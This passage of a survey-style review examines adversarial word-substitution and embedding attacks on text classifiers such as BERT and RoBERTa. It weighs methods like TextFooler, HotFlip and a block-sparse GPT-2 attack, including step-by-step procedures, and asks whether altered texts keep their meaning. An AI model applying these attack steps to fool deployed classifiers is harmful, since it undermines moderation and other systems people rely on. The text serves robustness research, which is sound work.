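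The ranking step also removes stop words (common words such as "the" and "when"), which may explain part of the gap. Without that step, the random choice could fall on these words, which have few useful synonyms. The filter also removes "none", which can carry a negation, so the attack leaves out some words that may be decisive.

Jin and colleagues write that finding the important words is trivial for an attacker who can inspect the gradients. This isn't always true, because in the negated sentence the gradient norm barely separates "not" from "the". The ablation doesn't test ranking words by gradient.

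### Replaced words and inserted words

Replacing a single word is sometimes enough to change a classifier's prediction. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) measured the share of successful attacks on BERT that changed only one word. It was 17.0% on AG News and 49.2% on MR for TextFooler, and 38.6% and 66.2% for CLARE, another substitution attack.

They then measured how often each word in BERT's vocabulary can change a label. A word's flip capability, $\kappa$, is the share of correctly classified texts whose label it can change by replacing a single existing word. Computing $\kappa$ exactly requires trying every word at every position in every text, which took 197 hours on a graphics processor for AG News and 115 for MR.

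The average word can change the label of 9.1% of the AG News texts and 16.2% of the MR texts. The top 0.1% of words can change up to 38.7% and 49.4%, respectively. Xu and colleagues noticed that in successful attacks, the word "online" repeatedly changed the label of business news to technology.

The flip capability describes the inserted word, so it doesn't identify decisive words in the original text. It also doesn't account for meaning, so replacing "good" with "bad" counts as a success. Even a neutral word can have a high value if it often replaces a decisive one. If "table" replaces "good", the only positive word in a review, the label may change because "good" is gone. This may help explain why 95% of the words in the vocabulary can each change the label of at least 6.5% of AG News texts and 12.4% of MR texts.

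*SMAB* (Pandey, Vashistha et al., 2025) measures the influence of the replaced word. The method hides a word, has a language model propose up to ten replacements that fit the context, and checks whether the classifier's label changes. A word's global sensitivity is a running average of these results over the sentences that contain it. To save time, a selection algorithm concentrates on the words that seem most sensitive so far.

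They tested this on about 35,000 variants of messages to US airlines, including some with changes that shouldn't affect the sentiment, such as a replaced name. Some of the estimates make sense, since "Newark" scored 0.04, "Jeremy" 0.09, "exceptional" 0.62 and "creepy" 0.76. But a meaningless username scored 0.93, higher than either opinion word. If this estimate is accurate, the classifier's label often depends on a string that has nothing to do with the sentiment.

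Pandey and colleagues found 104 words with an estimated sensitivity above 0.9. For about 83 of them, replacing the word changed the label of at least one test sentence. This test is lenient, because a frequent word appears in many sentences and only one label has to change. Replacing the other 21 or so changed no labels, despite their high estimated sensitivity.

The estimates are also coarse. Before averaging, the method rounds any result above zero up to 1, so a word that changes the label in one of ten replacements counts as much as one that does so in all ten. The estimates also depend on the selection algorithm. With one algorithm, every estimate was either below 0.1 or above 0.9, while with another they were spread over the whole range. Since the classifier was the same, at least one of these sets of estimates must be misleading.

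### Can gradients find the altered words?

*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* gives the best evidence on whether gradient norms can find decisive words. It reports how well different word rankings locate the words that an attack has changed. The altered texts, all of which fooled the classifier, come from IMDB, AG News and Yelp. The classifiers are RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two relatives of BERT. Two of the attacks replace whole words, and a third misspells them.

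The gradient ranking scores each word by the sum of its tokens' gradient norms. Another ranking follows the attention weights through the layers to estimate how much each word contributes. A third multiplies the attention weights by their gradients, and a random ranking serves as the baseline.

The measure of success is NDCG, which gives an altered word less weight the lower it ranks. A word at rank $i$ contributes $1/\log_2(i+1)$, and dividing the total by the best possible total gives a value between 0 and 1. If an attack changed two words and they are at ranks 1 and 3, the total is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The best possible total, with the words at ranks 1 and 2, is 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so the NDCG is 0.92.

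The gradient ranking was the best of the four for attacks that replace whole words. On AG News with RoBERTa, its NDCG for TextFooler's texts was above 0.7 over the top 20 words. On Yelp with the same classifier, its top 20 words included more than 80% of the altered words when the attack had changed one to six words. For the most heavily altered texts, attention found less than 40% of the altered words. Attention was more competitive when the attack misspelled words.

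TextFooler chooses replacements that lower the score of the correct class, so the new words help to produce the new label. These words often have large gradient norms, so an embedding attack on the altered text would move them far. This indirectly supports the idea that the most perturbed words tend to be decisive. But the gradients are computed on the altered text, which is usually close to the decision boundary because TextFooler stops once the label changes. They may not identify the decisive words in an ordinary text that is far from the boundary.

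Two details make the success look greater than it is. AG News items average 43 words, according to Jin and colleagues, so 20 words chosen at random would already include about 47% of the altered ones. Summing a word's gradient norms over its tokens also favours words with several tokens. A misspelling or a rare synonym often has more tokens than the word it replaces, which could raise its rank even if no single token is especially sensitive. This can't easily explain the advantage over attention, though, because the attention scores are also summed over tokens.

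The same work also tried integrated gradients, which can in principle deal with saturation. With RoBERTa on AG News texts altered by TextFooler, the method had an NDCG of about 0.64, and raising the number of steps from 10 to 100 hardly changed the score. Integrated gradients seem to have located the altered words no better than the plain gradient, although the two scores may be computed over different numbers of top-ranked words.

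The evidence from masking is less encouraging. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* also reports how far masking one word shifts the sentence representation (the average of the classifier's final vectors for all tokens). The shift is a cosine distance, averaged over 20 words per text.

| Words masked | Shift in unaltered texts | Shift in altered texts |
|---|---|---|
| Highest gradient norms | 0.014 | 0.028 |
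| Most attention | 0.014 | 0.028 |
| Random | 0.013 | 0.026 |

Masking the words with the largest gradient norms had hardly more effect than masking random words. The difference between altered and unaltered texts was almost the same with either method, which suggests that altered texts are more sensitive throughout, not only at the altered words. However, because 20 words were masked per text, the two sets of words must overlap considerably in short texts. A shift in the sentence representation also needn't change the label, so it is weaker evidence than a drop in the score would be.

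Xu and colleagues tested gradients differently. To avoid trying every replacement, they estimate the effect of replacing an embedding $v$ with $v'$ as $g \cdot (v' - v)$, where $g$ is the gradient. When $v'$ is the zero vector, this is gradient times embedding with the sign reversed. They compared estimates using the gradient at the original word with estimates using the gradient after a mask had replaced that word. For the same computing time, the masked version found more of the label changes that an exhaustive search would find. This fits the negated sentence, where the gradient at "not" is a poor guide to what happens without it.

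### Distance to the nearest token

A 2025 experiment with BERT on IMDB reviews swapped tokens for their nearest neighbours in embedding space. The swaps shifted the embeddings least for punctuation and numbers and most for rare words. This doesn't mean that rare words are the most decisive or that punctuation is irrelevant.

The shift depends only on how closely the vocabulary is packed around a token. If "7" and "8" have similar embeddings, swapping them produces a small shift in every review, whatever the label. One could compute these distances from the embedding table without running the classifier.

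The effect on the label also depends on the gradient. If a rare word moves by 1.2 in a direction where the margin changes by 0.1 per unit of distance, the margin changes by about 0.12. If a common word moves by only 0.3 but the margin changes by 2 per unit, the change is about 0.6, five times as large. A punctuation mark can therefore affect the label even if it has a close neighbour, as the colon in La Malfa and colleagues' health item may have done.

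## What happens to the meaning of the sentence?

A changed label is an error only if the original label still fits the text. This is hard to judge for perturbed embeddings because they usually match no word, so people can't read them. One could treat each vector as the nearest word, compare sentence representations, or rely on the classifier's output. Each method has a serious flaw, so many researchers convert the vectors back into words and judge the resulting text.

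### Reading a vector as the nearest word

If the perturbation is small enough, the nearest word is always the original one. Let $v$ be a word's embedding and $d$ the distance from $v$ to the nearest other word. Suppose the attacker adds a perturbation $r$ that is shorter than $d/2$. For any other word $w$,

$$\|(v + r) - w\| \ge \|v - w\| - \|r\| \ge d - \|r\| > \frac{d}{2} > \|r\|$$

Since $\|r\|$ is the distance from the perturbed vector to $v$, the triangle inequality implies that the perturbed vector is closer to $v$ than to any other word. If this holds at every position, projecting each vector to its nearest word returns the original text and removes the attack.

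The proof works for any norm, as long as the same norm measures the perturbation and the distances between words. It also works for angles, which covers attacks that use cosine similarity to find the nearest word. In BERT-tiny, the two closest tokens are 0.030 apart in the L-infinity norm, so every perturbation below 0.015 projects back to the original token.

Many longer perturbations also project back to the original word. In the L2 norm, another word at distance $d$ becomes nearer than the original only if $\|r\| \cos\theta > d/2$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the perturbation and the direction to that word. A perturbation pointing straight at the word must be longer than $d/2$, and one with a cosine of 0.3 must be longer than about $1.67d$. Gradient attacks don't target particular words, and Sato and colleagues found that unrestricted perturbations barely matched the direction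 to any word.

Barham and Feizi perturbed IMDB reviews with three training methods, and the perturbed word vectors mostly stayed closer to the original word than to any other. The perturbed reviews were also only slightly less likely than the originals under a language model trained on IMDB reviews. The model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts a text, was 122.5 for reviews perturbed by the method of Miyato and colleagues and 117.9 for the originals.

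If we treat the perturbed input as the original sentence, the text hasn't changed, so any change of label is an error. But this reading ignores the perturbation, which is what the classifier responds to, and we can't tell from it whether the classifier would make the same error on a text that someone could write.

### Comparing representations and outputs

A sentence representation can reflect small changes in word vectors that are lost when each vector is converted back to a word. A separate sentence encoder has its own embedding table and normally accepts only text, so it can't process vectors made for another classifier. That leaves only the classifier's own sentence representation. The classifier computes the label from this representation, so an attack that changes the label must also change the representation. That change therefore isn't independent evidence that the sentence's meaning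 has changed.

In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) measured how small shifts develop inside BERT, using the nearest-neighbour token swaps in IMDB reviews described earlier. For each of 500 reviews, they took the five swaps that moved the embeddings least and measured the L2 distance between the original and altered hidden states (the vectors a layer produces) after each of the 12 layers. The average distance generally grew with depth but fell at the last layer, and it varied more between reviews in deeper layers.

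Conti and colleagues attribute the fall in distance at the end to fine-tuning, which adapts the last layer to the task. If they are right, the last layer drops differences that don't affect the sentiment, which is appropriate when the swap only changes a comma. The earlier growth is harder to interpret, since distances can increase just because the hidden vectors get longer. Each swap moves an embedding all the way to another token, so the result may not apply to perturbations of less than half that distance.

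The same experiment shows that the nearest words can badly misdescribe what a network has computed. In one scathing review, the token nearest to the hidden state at "ashamed" was still "ashamed" after nine layers, but after the tenth it was a marker that separates texts. Reading the whole last layer this way turned the review into a string consisting mostly of the word "scenery". These vectors evidently have some function in the classifier, but their nearest words don't show what it is.

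The remaining answer is that the classifier's output determines what a vector means. PerturbScore uses outputs similarly, to find perturbations that have the same effect as replacing a word. Outputs are a reasonable way to measure an effect, but if they also determined meaning, the classifier could never be wrong, because any text it labelled negative would be negative. To call a label wrong, we need a standard outside the classifier, which in practice means a readable text and a person to read it.

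### Projection to words

The simplest method runs a continuous attack and then replaces each perturbed embedding with the nearest word. With a small perturbation budget, this returns the original text. If the attacker raises the budget until some words change, many others may change too.

In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu and colleagues compared this method with attacks that choose real words more carefully. The table shows results for an LSTM with attention that labels Yelp reviews of up to 50 tokens. The model was 96.8% accurate on unaltered reviews, and Xu and colleagues tuned each attack to lower this to roughly 70%.

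| Attack | Choice of words | Accuracy under attack | Word overlap (BLEU) | Sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGM, sign of the gradient | nearest word at every position | 72.7% | 2.7 | below 0 |
| FGVM, gradient itself | nearest word at every position | 77.8% | 4.6 | below 0 |
| DeepFool | nearest word at every position | 72.1% | 3.1 | below 0 |
| TYC | nearest words, one position at a time | 75.3% | 41.2 | below 0 |
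| HotFlip | gradient estimate for each replacement | 75.3% | 80.0 | 0.38 |
| TextFooler | synonyms for the most important words | 73.6% | 88.5 | 0.84 |

BLEU measures overlap with the original text on a scale from 0 to 100, and the scores were computed only on texts that fooled the classifier. Sentence similarity is the cosine between the two texts' Universal Sentence Encoder representations. The first three attacks replaced nearly all of the text. TYC uses the same kind of projection but replaces one word at a time, and it preserved far more of the text. Much of the damage therefore comes from projecting every position at once.

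*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2018) avoids off-vocabulary vectors. It uses the formula given earlier, $g \cdot (v' - v)$, to estimate how much each replacement would raise the loss, where $v$ and $v'$ are the old and new embeddings and $g$ is the loss gradient at $v$.

One forward and one backward pass provide the gradients at all positions, and dot products with these gradients estimate the effect of every possible replacement. For a text of 20 words and a vocabulary of 10,000, testing each replacement directly would take about 200,000 forward passes. To change several words, the attack keeps a few promising texts at each stage and recomputes the gradient for each.

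The estimate favors replacements whose embeddings are far from the original word's. Suppose the gradient at "good" is (1.2, 0.5), and the embedding changes by (0.2, 0.1) if the replacement is "decent" and by (1.5, −0.4) if it is "table". The estimates are 0.29 and 1.6, so the attack would choose "table", although a linear approximation is usually less reliable over such a distance. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore require the original word and its replacement to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 and the same part of speech. They also exclude stop words and other forms of the original word.

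GBDA, the attack by Guo and colleagues, instead optimises token probabilities and draws tokens from them. It needs a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the text. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a 43-token text requires about 2.2 million probabilities.

Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2022), in *Block-Sparse Adversarial Attack to Fool Transformer-Based Text Classifiers*, return to projection but combine it with the penalty on the sum of the words' L2 norms that leaves most words unchanged. Their attack on a GPT-2 classifier works as follows:

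1. Take a gradient step that raises the classifier's loss and keeps the penalty low.
2. At each position, find the token whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the perturbed vector.
3. If this gives a text that the attack hasn't tried before, continue from that text's embeddings. Otherwise, continue from the perturbed vectors.
4. Repeat until the label changes or the attack reaches its limit on steps. If it fails, reduce the penalty and continue.

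Step 3 deals with the half-distance problem. When the projection returns a text the attack has already tried, the attack keeps the small movements, which can add up until a word changes. Sadrizadeh and colleagues compared their attack with GBDA on AG News, Yelp and MNLI. MNLI uses the same task as SNLI, in which the classifier compares one sentence, the hypothesis, with another, the premise.

| Text under attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after block-sparse attack | Similarity | Accuracy after GBDA | Similarity |
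|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 94.8% | 0.4% | 0.87 | 6.6% | 0.90 |
| MNLI, premise | 81.7% | 3.0% | 0.85 | 2.8% | 0.82 |
| MNLI, hypothesis | 81.7% | 1.3% | 0.82 | 11.0% | 0.88 |
| Yelp | 97.8% | 1.8% | 0.87 | 2.9% | 0.94 |

Both attacks almost always succeed. In every row, however, the attack that leaves the classifier with lower accuracy also has the lower similarity score, so part of its advantage may come from changing the text more. The similarity scores again come from the Universal Sentence Encoder, and people may judge the same texts differently.

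Another way to preserve meaning is to restrict the candidate words before projecting. *SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) allows only misspellings, dictionary synonyms and words that BERT represents similarly in context, which gives an average of about 12 candidates per word. The attack replaces a perturbed embedding with the nearest candidate. On Yelp reviews with five possible star ratings, it changed BERT's label in 97.6% of cases while altering 4.3% of the words.

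### Asking people whether the meaning survives

Xu and colleagues argue that only people can judge whether a text has kept its label. They used the three best attacks from their comparison, TYC, HotFlip and TextFooler. For each attack and strength, they sampled 25 texts that had been flipped from positive to negative and 25 that had been flipped the other way. Crowd workers judged whether the altered text was a good paraphrase, how natural it sounded, and whether its sentiment was positive, negative or unclear. Workers had to pass a quiz first, and the researchers checked them throughout with hidden control questions.

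Only TextFooler produced good paraphrases. HotFlip's texts scored poorly despite their high word overlap. The Universal Sentence Encoder's similarity scores matched the workers' ratings more closely. A BERT model trained to classify sentences as acceptable or unacceptable English did not help, because it rated even incoherent strings of words as very acceptable.

TextFooler's texts also had the least effect on a separate BERT classifier, while TYC's had the most. An attack may fool several classifiers because it changed the meaning so much that the new label is reasonable. Transfer to other classifiers therefore isn't good evidence of a shared error unless people confirm that the original label still applies.

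Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, looked at individual replacements. They ran four attacks on BERT with 1,000 texts each from AG News and Yelp. TextFooler chooses candidates from synonym-based word vectors, and PWWS chooses them from a dictionary. BERT-Attack and BAE use words that BERT predicts for the position. For each attack, workers saw 100 replacements, each shown in an 11-word window, and rated how far they agreed that the meaning was the same, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree").

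| Attack | Success on AG News | Success on Yelp | Average rating | Rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 90.5% | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 65.0% | 92.2% | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.4% | 93.5% | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 14.3% | 31.5% | 1.85 | 3% |

A rating of 5 means only "somewhat agree", and most replacements did not reach it. BAE did worst, although it requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.936, while BERT-Attack requires only 0.2. A word can fit the context and still change the meaning, as when "bad" replaces "good".

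Hauser and colleagues then estimated how many successful attacks consist entirely of valid replacements. If a share $p$ of replacements is valid, and each is valid independently of the others, a text with $i$ replacements is valid with probability $p^i$. For TextFooler, $p$ is 0.24, which gives 24% for one replacement, 5.8% for two and 1.4% for three. They averaged over the number of words each attack changed and estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successes and about 1% of BAE's were valid. Their claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks don't preserve meaning is based on these estimates.

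They admit the independence assumption is false, but argue the true share is probably even lower, because the last replacement tends to be the weakest and people are stricter about several changes at once. However, valid replacements may cluster in the same texts. If every text had three changes, and all three were valid in 24% of texts and none were in the rest, 24% of the attacks would be valid instead of 1.4%. The range of 96% to 99% is therefore less certain than it looks, although the low ratings do not depend on this calculation.

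Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, avoided the assumption by showing people whole texts. Five annotators, all native English speakers or certified at the highest level, saw up to 100 pairs of texts for each attack and dataset. They rated from 1 to 4 how far they agreed that the two texts had similar meanings. Pairs with an average rating of at least 2.5 counted as similar. The table shows TextFooler's success against RoBERTa when the Universal Sentence Encoder checks similarity, before and after excluding the texts rated below 2.5.

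| Dataset | Success rate | Success rate after human judgement | Share of successes excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 75.4% | 20.4% | 73% |
| Hate speech tweets | 69.1% | 27.0% | 61% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 96.4% | 41.5% | 57% |
| Yelp reviews | 90.5% | 7.2% | 92% |

Herel and colleagues conclude that up to 70% of adversarial examples should be discarded, but their figures are higher than that for Yelp and slightly higher for offensive tweets, and the average over the four datasets is about 71%. Yelp reviews are much longer than the other texts, so changing a tenth of the words gives annotators many more chances to notice a difference.

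These shares are still lower than the 96% to 99% that Hauser and colleagues reported, probably in part because of the question participants were asked. Hauser and colleagues predicted that people would be more lenient when comparing two long texts than when shown a highlighted change, because they wouldn't look at the details. The instructions matter too. In a first test run of the Hauser study, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, so the researchers had to explain that fitting the same context isn't enough.

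### Why an encoder can miss a reversed meaning

Many sentence encoders make the same mistake as those workers, for the same reason that word embeddings often place "good" near "bad". The Universal Sentence Encoder learns partly by predicting what surrounds a given text, and BERT learns to predict hidden words from their context. Such training does little to separate opposites that fit the same contexts.

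In an example from Herel and colleagues, the Universal Sentence Encoder gives "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a similarity score of 0.90. Replacing "good" with "tasty" instead gives 0.89, so the sentence with the opposite meaning scores slightly higher than the one with an odd but positive word.

Longer sentences can make the problem worse. Suppose an encoder averages one vector per word, and the vectors are orthogonal and have length 1. Replacing one of five words with an unrelated word gives a similarity of 4/5, or 0.8. With 20 words, the similarity is 19/20, or 0.95, which would pass BAE's threshold of 0.936. Real encoders are usually more complex, but the calculation shows how a high threshold can let through a decisive change in a long text.

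Herel and colleagues propose an encoder that averages sentence vectors from seven small classifiers trained on labelled data, including sentiment data. It gives the "bad" version a similarity score of 0.63 and the "tasty" version 0.95. When TextFooler used this encoder as its similarity check, human judges rejected about 31% of successful attacks on Rotten Tomatoes and 58% on Yelp. That is a clear improvement, but the encoder may partly be measuring whether the sentiment has stayed the same, since few readers would say that "good" and "tasty" mean the same thing in a film review.

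A threshold's effect also depends on which versions of the text the attack compares. Hauser and colleagues found that the TextFooler implementation they used compares each new version with the previous one, so the text can drift from the original in small steps. When they compared every version with the original instead, TextFooler's success fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp.

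### Is the new label an error?

Replacing a decisive word can change a sentence's true label, and a classifier that changes its label to match has made no error. For example, Ebrahimi and colleagues expect a model to change its prediction when "bad" replaces "good" in "this was a good movie". *Breaking BERT* (Subedi, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tweet complaining that clothes are "so expensive in little sizes". Replacing "expensive" with "cheap" changes the sentiment, but replacing "little" with "petite" does not.

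This is a particular problem for attacks that target the words that most affect the classifier's score. If the classifier has learned its task, many of those words should also be decisive for a reader. An attack can then succeed by changing what the text says, and its success rate will partly measure how well the classifier responds to the right words.

A classifier can also fail by keeping its label when the meaning of a sentence changes. If it still labelled "The acting is good" as positive after "bad" replaced "good", it would be stable but wrong. La Malfa and colleagues guaranteed that no single word replacement could change the labels of some IMDB reviews. This guarantee covers antonyms as well as synonyms. That may be appropriate for a long review with many opinions, but for a sentence with one opinion word it would guarantee an error, because the label should change when an antonym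 replaces that word.

Some published examples are hard to classify. Sadrizadeh and colleagues replaced "Most" with "Many" in the sentence "Most rock concerts take place in the Sultan's Pool amphitheatre". GPT-2 then classified the sentence as following from the premise that the venue stages rock concerts in summer. The claim with "many" is weaker, so a reader might agree that it follows. They also replaced "Linux" with "PC" in an AG News story about mobile network equipment, and the label changed from Sci/Tech to Business. The replacement makes the story factually wrong, but most readers would still call it technology news.

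Other examples are much clearer. In SemAttack, Wang and colleagues replaced "experienced" with "skilled" in a review that says a business needs to hire experienced sales staff, and BERT's label changed from the most negative rating to the most positive. Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced "good" with "terrific" in a negative review that calls "Enigma" a good name for such an obtuse film. This strengthens the praise for the name but doesn't change the verdict on the film. Changes to function words can also flip a label, as when Sato and colleagues changed "this sorry movie" to "that sorry movie".

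Word frequencies may explain why near-synonyms can have this effect. Hauser and colleagues found that the words TextFooler removed from AG News items occurred a median of 736 times in the training data, compared with 18 times for the words it inserted. On Yelp, 73% of the removed words were relatively more common in the correct class, but only 45% of the inserted words were. A replacement can therefore mean the same thing to a reader but give the classifier different statistical evidence, or almost none.

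Two experiments directly tested whether readers keep the original label. Wang and colleagues showed annotators 50 unaltered and 50 altered Yelp reviews and asked them to choose between the true label and the attack's target label. They chose the true label for 95.6% of the unaltered reviews and 93.9% of the altered ones, while BERT misclassified every altered review. This is good evidence that the alterations didn't reverse the reviews' sentiment. The test couldn't detect a smaller shift, such as from one star to two, because the wrong label was always at the opposite end of the scale.

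Ebrahimi and colleagues ran a similar test with misspellings that fooled a classifier that reads individual characters. Their participants' median accuracy on AG News was 87.5% for unaltered items and 85.7% for altered ones. In one item, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the classifier's label from world news, with 57% confidence, to Sci/Tech, with 95% confidence.

Errors of this kind become much rarer when the attack has to stay close to the original meaning. Under HotFlip's strict constraints, Ebrahimi and colleagues could create only 41 adversarial examples by changing one or two words, or 2% of the SST sentences their classifier had labelled correctly. When Hauser and colleagues raised TextFooler's thresholds to 0.8 for word similarity and 0.9 for sentence similarity, its success rate fell to 7.5% on AG News and 11.1% on Yelp. Some of these successful attacks may still have changed the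 meaning, because similarity scores are imperfect. Stricter thresholds can also exclude valid replacements, since workers accepted some with lower scores.

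## Do sentiment and topic classifiers respond differently?

The sentiment of a review often depends on a few opinion words and any negation attached to them, while a news item tends to contain several words that indicate its topic. Replacing "good" in "The acting is good" with "bad" should change the label. But "The striker scored twice in the cup final" is still recognizably about sport if any one of "striker", "scored" or "cup" is removed. This suggests the hypothesis that changing one word fools a sentiment classifier more often than a topic classifier.

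The hypothesis is about replacing words and may not hold for perturbed embeddings. Suppose the averaging classifier from the earlier examples receives two texts of four words each. In the first, one word scores 2 and the others score 0, while in the second, every word scores 0.5, so both texts average 0.5. Replacing the strongest word with a neutral one lowers the first average to 0 but the second only to 0.375. When all the embeddings can change, the safe radius is 1 for both texts, because the gradient doesn't depend on how the score is distributed among the words. In this classifier, repeated evidence therefore helps against substitution attacks but not against a continuous attack on the whole text.

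### Measuring the sensitivity of a task

Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, developed a measure that comes close to testing the hypothesis. It estimates how many separate parts of a text could each change the label if someone rewrote only that part:

1. Hide a group of words $P$ and have a language model fill the gap in ten ways that fit the rest of the text.
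2. Score each version with a strong classifier on a scale from −1 to 1. The variance of these scores is the group's sensitivity.
3. Divide the text into non-overlapping groups so that their sensitivities add up to the largest possible total. This total is the text's block sensitivity.

As a formula, where $X$ is a random text that agrees with $x$ outside the group $P_i$:

$$bs(f, x) = \max_{P_1, \dots, P_k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{Var}\big(f(X) \mid X \text{ agrees with } x \text{ outside } P_i\big)$$

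In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", the language model's replacements for "funny" included "bleak" and "beautiful", and the variance was 0.58. In "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", the other adjectives made a negative word unlikely, so the replacements for one adjective were all positive and the variance was 0. Over all groups, the first sentence had a block sensitivity of 1.88, and three separate parts of it could each change the label. The second had a block sensitivity of 0.93, and changing its label required rewriting several words at once.

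Hahn and colleagues estimated block sensitivity for 15 tasks. Their estimates were mostly below 3 for sentiment and other simple text classification tasks, and highest for tasks that need reasoning, such as deciding whether one passage implies another. None of the 15 tasks was topic classification, so the results can't show whether sentiment is more sensitive than topic.

Block sensitivity is also an imperfect measure for this comparison, because it can be about 1 both for a text with one decisive word and for a text with ten redundant words. The ten words can form a single group, and changing them all together can change the label, just as changing the one decisive word can. Restricting every group to a single word would distinguish the two texts, because the redundant one would then score close to 0. Hahn and colleagues computed this single-word version too, but for the same tasks.

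Their analysis used SST-2, which includes a human sentiment label for each phrase within a sentence. In 445 sentences, a mixture of positive and negative phrases strongly predicted high sensitivity, while sentence length did not. For example, "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior" has three positive phrases and five negative ones. When people labelled the rewritten versions of 60 SST-2 sentences, the resulting sensitivities correlated at 0.85 with those from the classifier, so the pattern isn't only a property of one network.

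A news story can also contain mixed evidence. One about a computer company leaving a foreign market could be classified as technology, business or world news. If mixed evidence makes a text more sensitive to perturbations, the difference in sensitivity between two datasets may depend on how many mixed texts each contains, whatever the task.

### Changing one word

La Malfa and colleagues applied the same methods to two sentiment datasets and two topic datasets. The table shows their results for 50-dimensional embeddings. The guaranteed radius applies to continuous perturbations of one word's embedding, while the last two columns cover word substitutions. "GloVe Twitter" is GloVe trained on Twitter messages.

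| Embedding | Dataset | Task | Continuous: guaranteed L2 radius | Substitution: texts with a successful replacement | Substitution: words with a successful replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for the task | IMDB | sentiment | 0.394 | 6.0% | 1.4% |
| Trained for the task | SST | sentiment | 0.029 | 52.2% | 19.9% |
| Trained for the task | AG News | topic | 0.015 to 0.106 | 50.0% | 15.6% |
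| GloVe | IMDB | sentiment | 0.133 | 39.7% | 5.1% |
| GloVe | SST | sentiment | 0.053 | 81.1% | 37.4% |
| GloVe | AG News | topic | 0.040 to 0.283 | 22.4% | 10.8% |
| GloVe | NEWS | topic | 0.013 | 96.5% | 34.0% |
| GloVe Twitter | IMDB | sentiment | 0.143 | 47.0% | 7.7% |
| GloVe Twitter | SST | sentiment | 0.059 | 78.1% | 36.3% |
| GloVe Twitter | AG News | topic | 0.050 to 0.354 | 21.4% | 6.6% |
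| GloVe Twitter | NEWS | topic | 0.009 | 90.9% | 30.6% |

The AG News radii are ranges because the detailed results give them in the L-infinity norm. A summary table in the same work appears to give L2 values, but these match the L-infinity values divided by the L2 diameter, which is not a valid conversion between the norms. With 50 numbers per embedding, the L2 radius is between 1 and $\sqrt{50}$ (about 7.1) times the L-infinity radius. These ranges are too wide to rank AG News against SST with any of the three embeddings, or against IMDB with either kind of GloVe.

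The substitution results don't give a consistent order either. One replacement changed the label of far more AG News items than IMDB reviews with task-trained embeddings, but fewer with either kind of GloVe. The task-trained AG News classifier was much less accurate than the GloVe one, so many of its correct predictions were probably close to the decision boundary.

SST and NEWS make a better-matched pair, since texts in both average about 17 words. With GloVe, a single replacement changed the label of 96.5% of NEWS texts and 81.1% of SST texts, and the guaranteed radius was about a quarter as large for NEWS. The hypothesis predicts the opposite, that NEWS should be harder to attack. But the NEWS classifier was also less accurate (62.5%, compared with 82.4% for SST) and had seven classes instead of two, and the two sets of radii may come from different kinds of network. The results show no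 advantage for topic classifiers, though these differences could be hiding one.

The last two columns give a rough idea of how many words could change the label in a vulnerable text. For AG News with GloVe, 10.8% of all words could change the label and 22.4% of texts were vulnerable, which works out to nearly half the words in a vulnerable text on average. The share for SST is also nearly half. If a few polar words decided the sentiment, the share should have been far smaller. Such a high share suggests that many of these texts were close enough to the boundary for almost any perturbation to change the label.

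### Changing several words

TextFooler, a word-substitution attack, can replace as many words as it needs, so the share of words it changes is more informative than its success rate. Jin and colleagues ran it on three kinds of classifier with three sentiment datasets and AG News. The number of changed words below is the average text length multiplied by the share changed.

| Classifier | Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share of words changed | Words changed, approx. | Sentence similarity |
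|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | MR | 78.0% | 2.8% | 14.3% | 3 | 0.68 |
| Convolutional | IMDB | 89.2% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 8 | 0.89 |
| Convolutional | Yelp | 93.8% | 1.1% | 8.3% | 13 | 0.82 |
| Convolutional | AG News | 91.5% | 1.5% | 15.2% | 7 | 0.76 |
| LSTM | MR | 80.7% | 3.1% | 14.9% | 3 | 0.67 |
| LSTM | IMDB | 89.8% | 0.3% | 5.1% | 11 | 0.87 |
| LSTM | Yelp | 96.0% | 2.1% | 10.6% | 16 | 0.79 |
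| LSTM | AG News | 91.3% | 3.8% | 18.6% | 8 | 0.63 |
| BERT | MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 3 | 0.65 |
| BERT | IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 13 | 0.86 |
| BERT | Yelp | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 21 | 0.74 |
| BERT | AG News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 9 | 0.57 |

With every classifier, TextFooler changed the largest share of words on AG News. This fits the hypothesis, but differences in text length complicate the comparison. AG News items average 43 words, compared with 152 for Yelp and 215 for IMDB, and the attack changed fewer words per item on AG News than on either review dataset. The topic classifiers therefore look harder to fool than the Yelp and IMDB ones when measured by the share of words changed, but easier when measured by the number.

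MR sentences average only 20 words, so comparing them with the longer AG News items helps to separate the two explanations. AG News has a higher share than MR with all three classifiers, the opposite of what we would expect if the share simply fell as texts got longer. With the LSTM and BERT, the altered news items are also less similar to the originals. This is modest evidence that topic labels depend on more words. Another possibility is that the important words in news are harder to replace. A company name or technical term may have no synonyms, unlike "good", so the attack may have to change several less important words instead.

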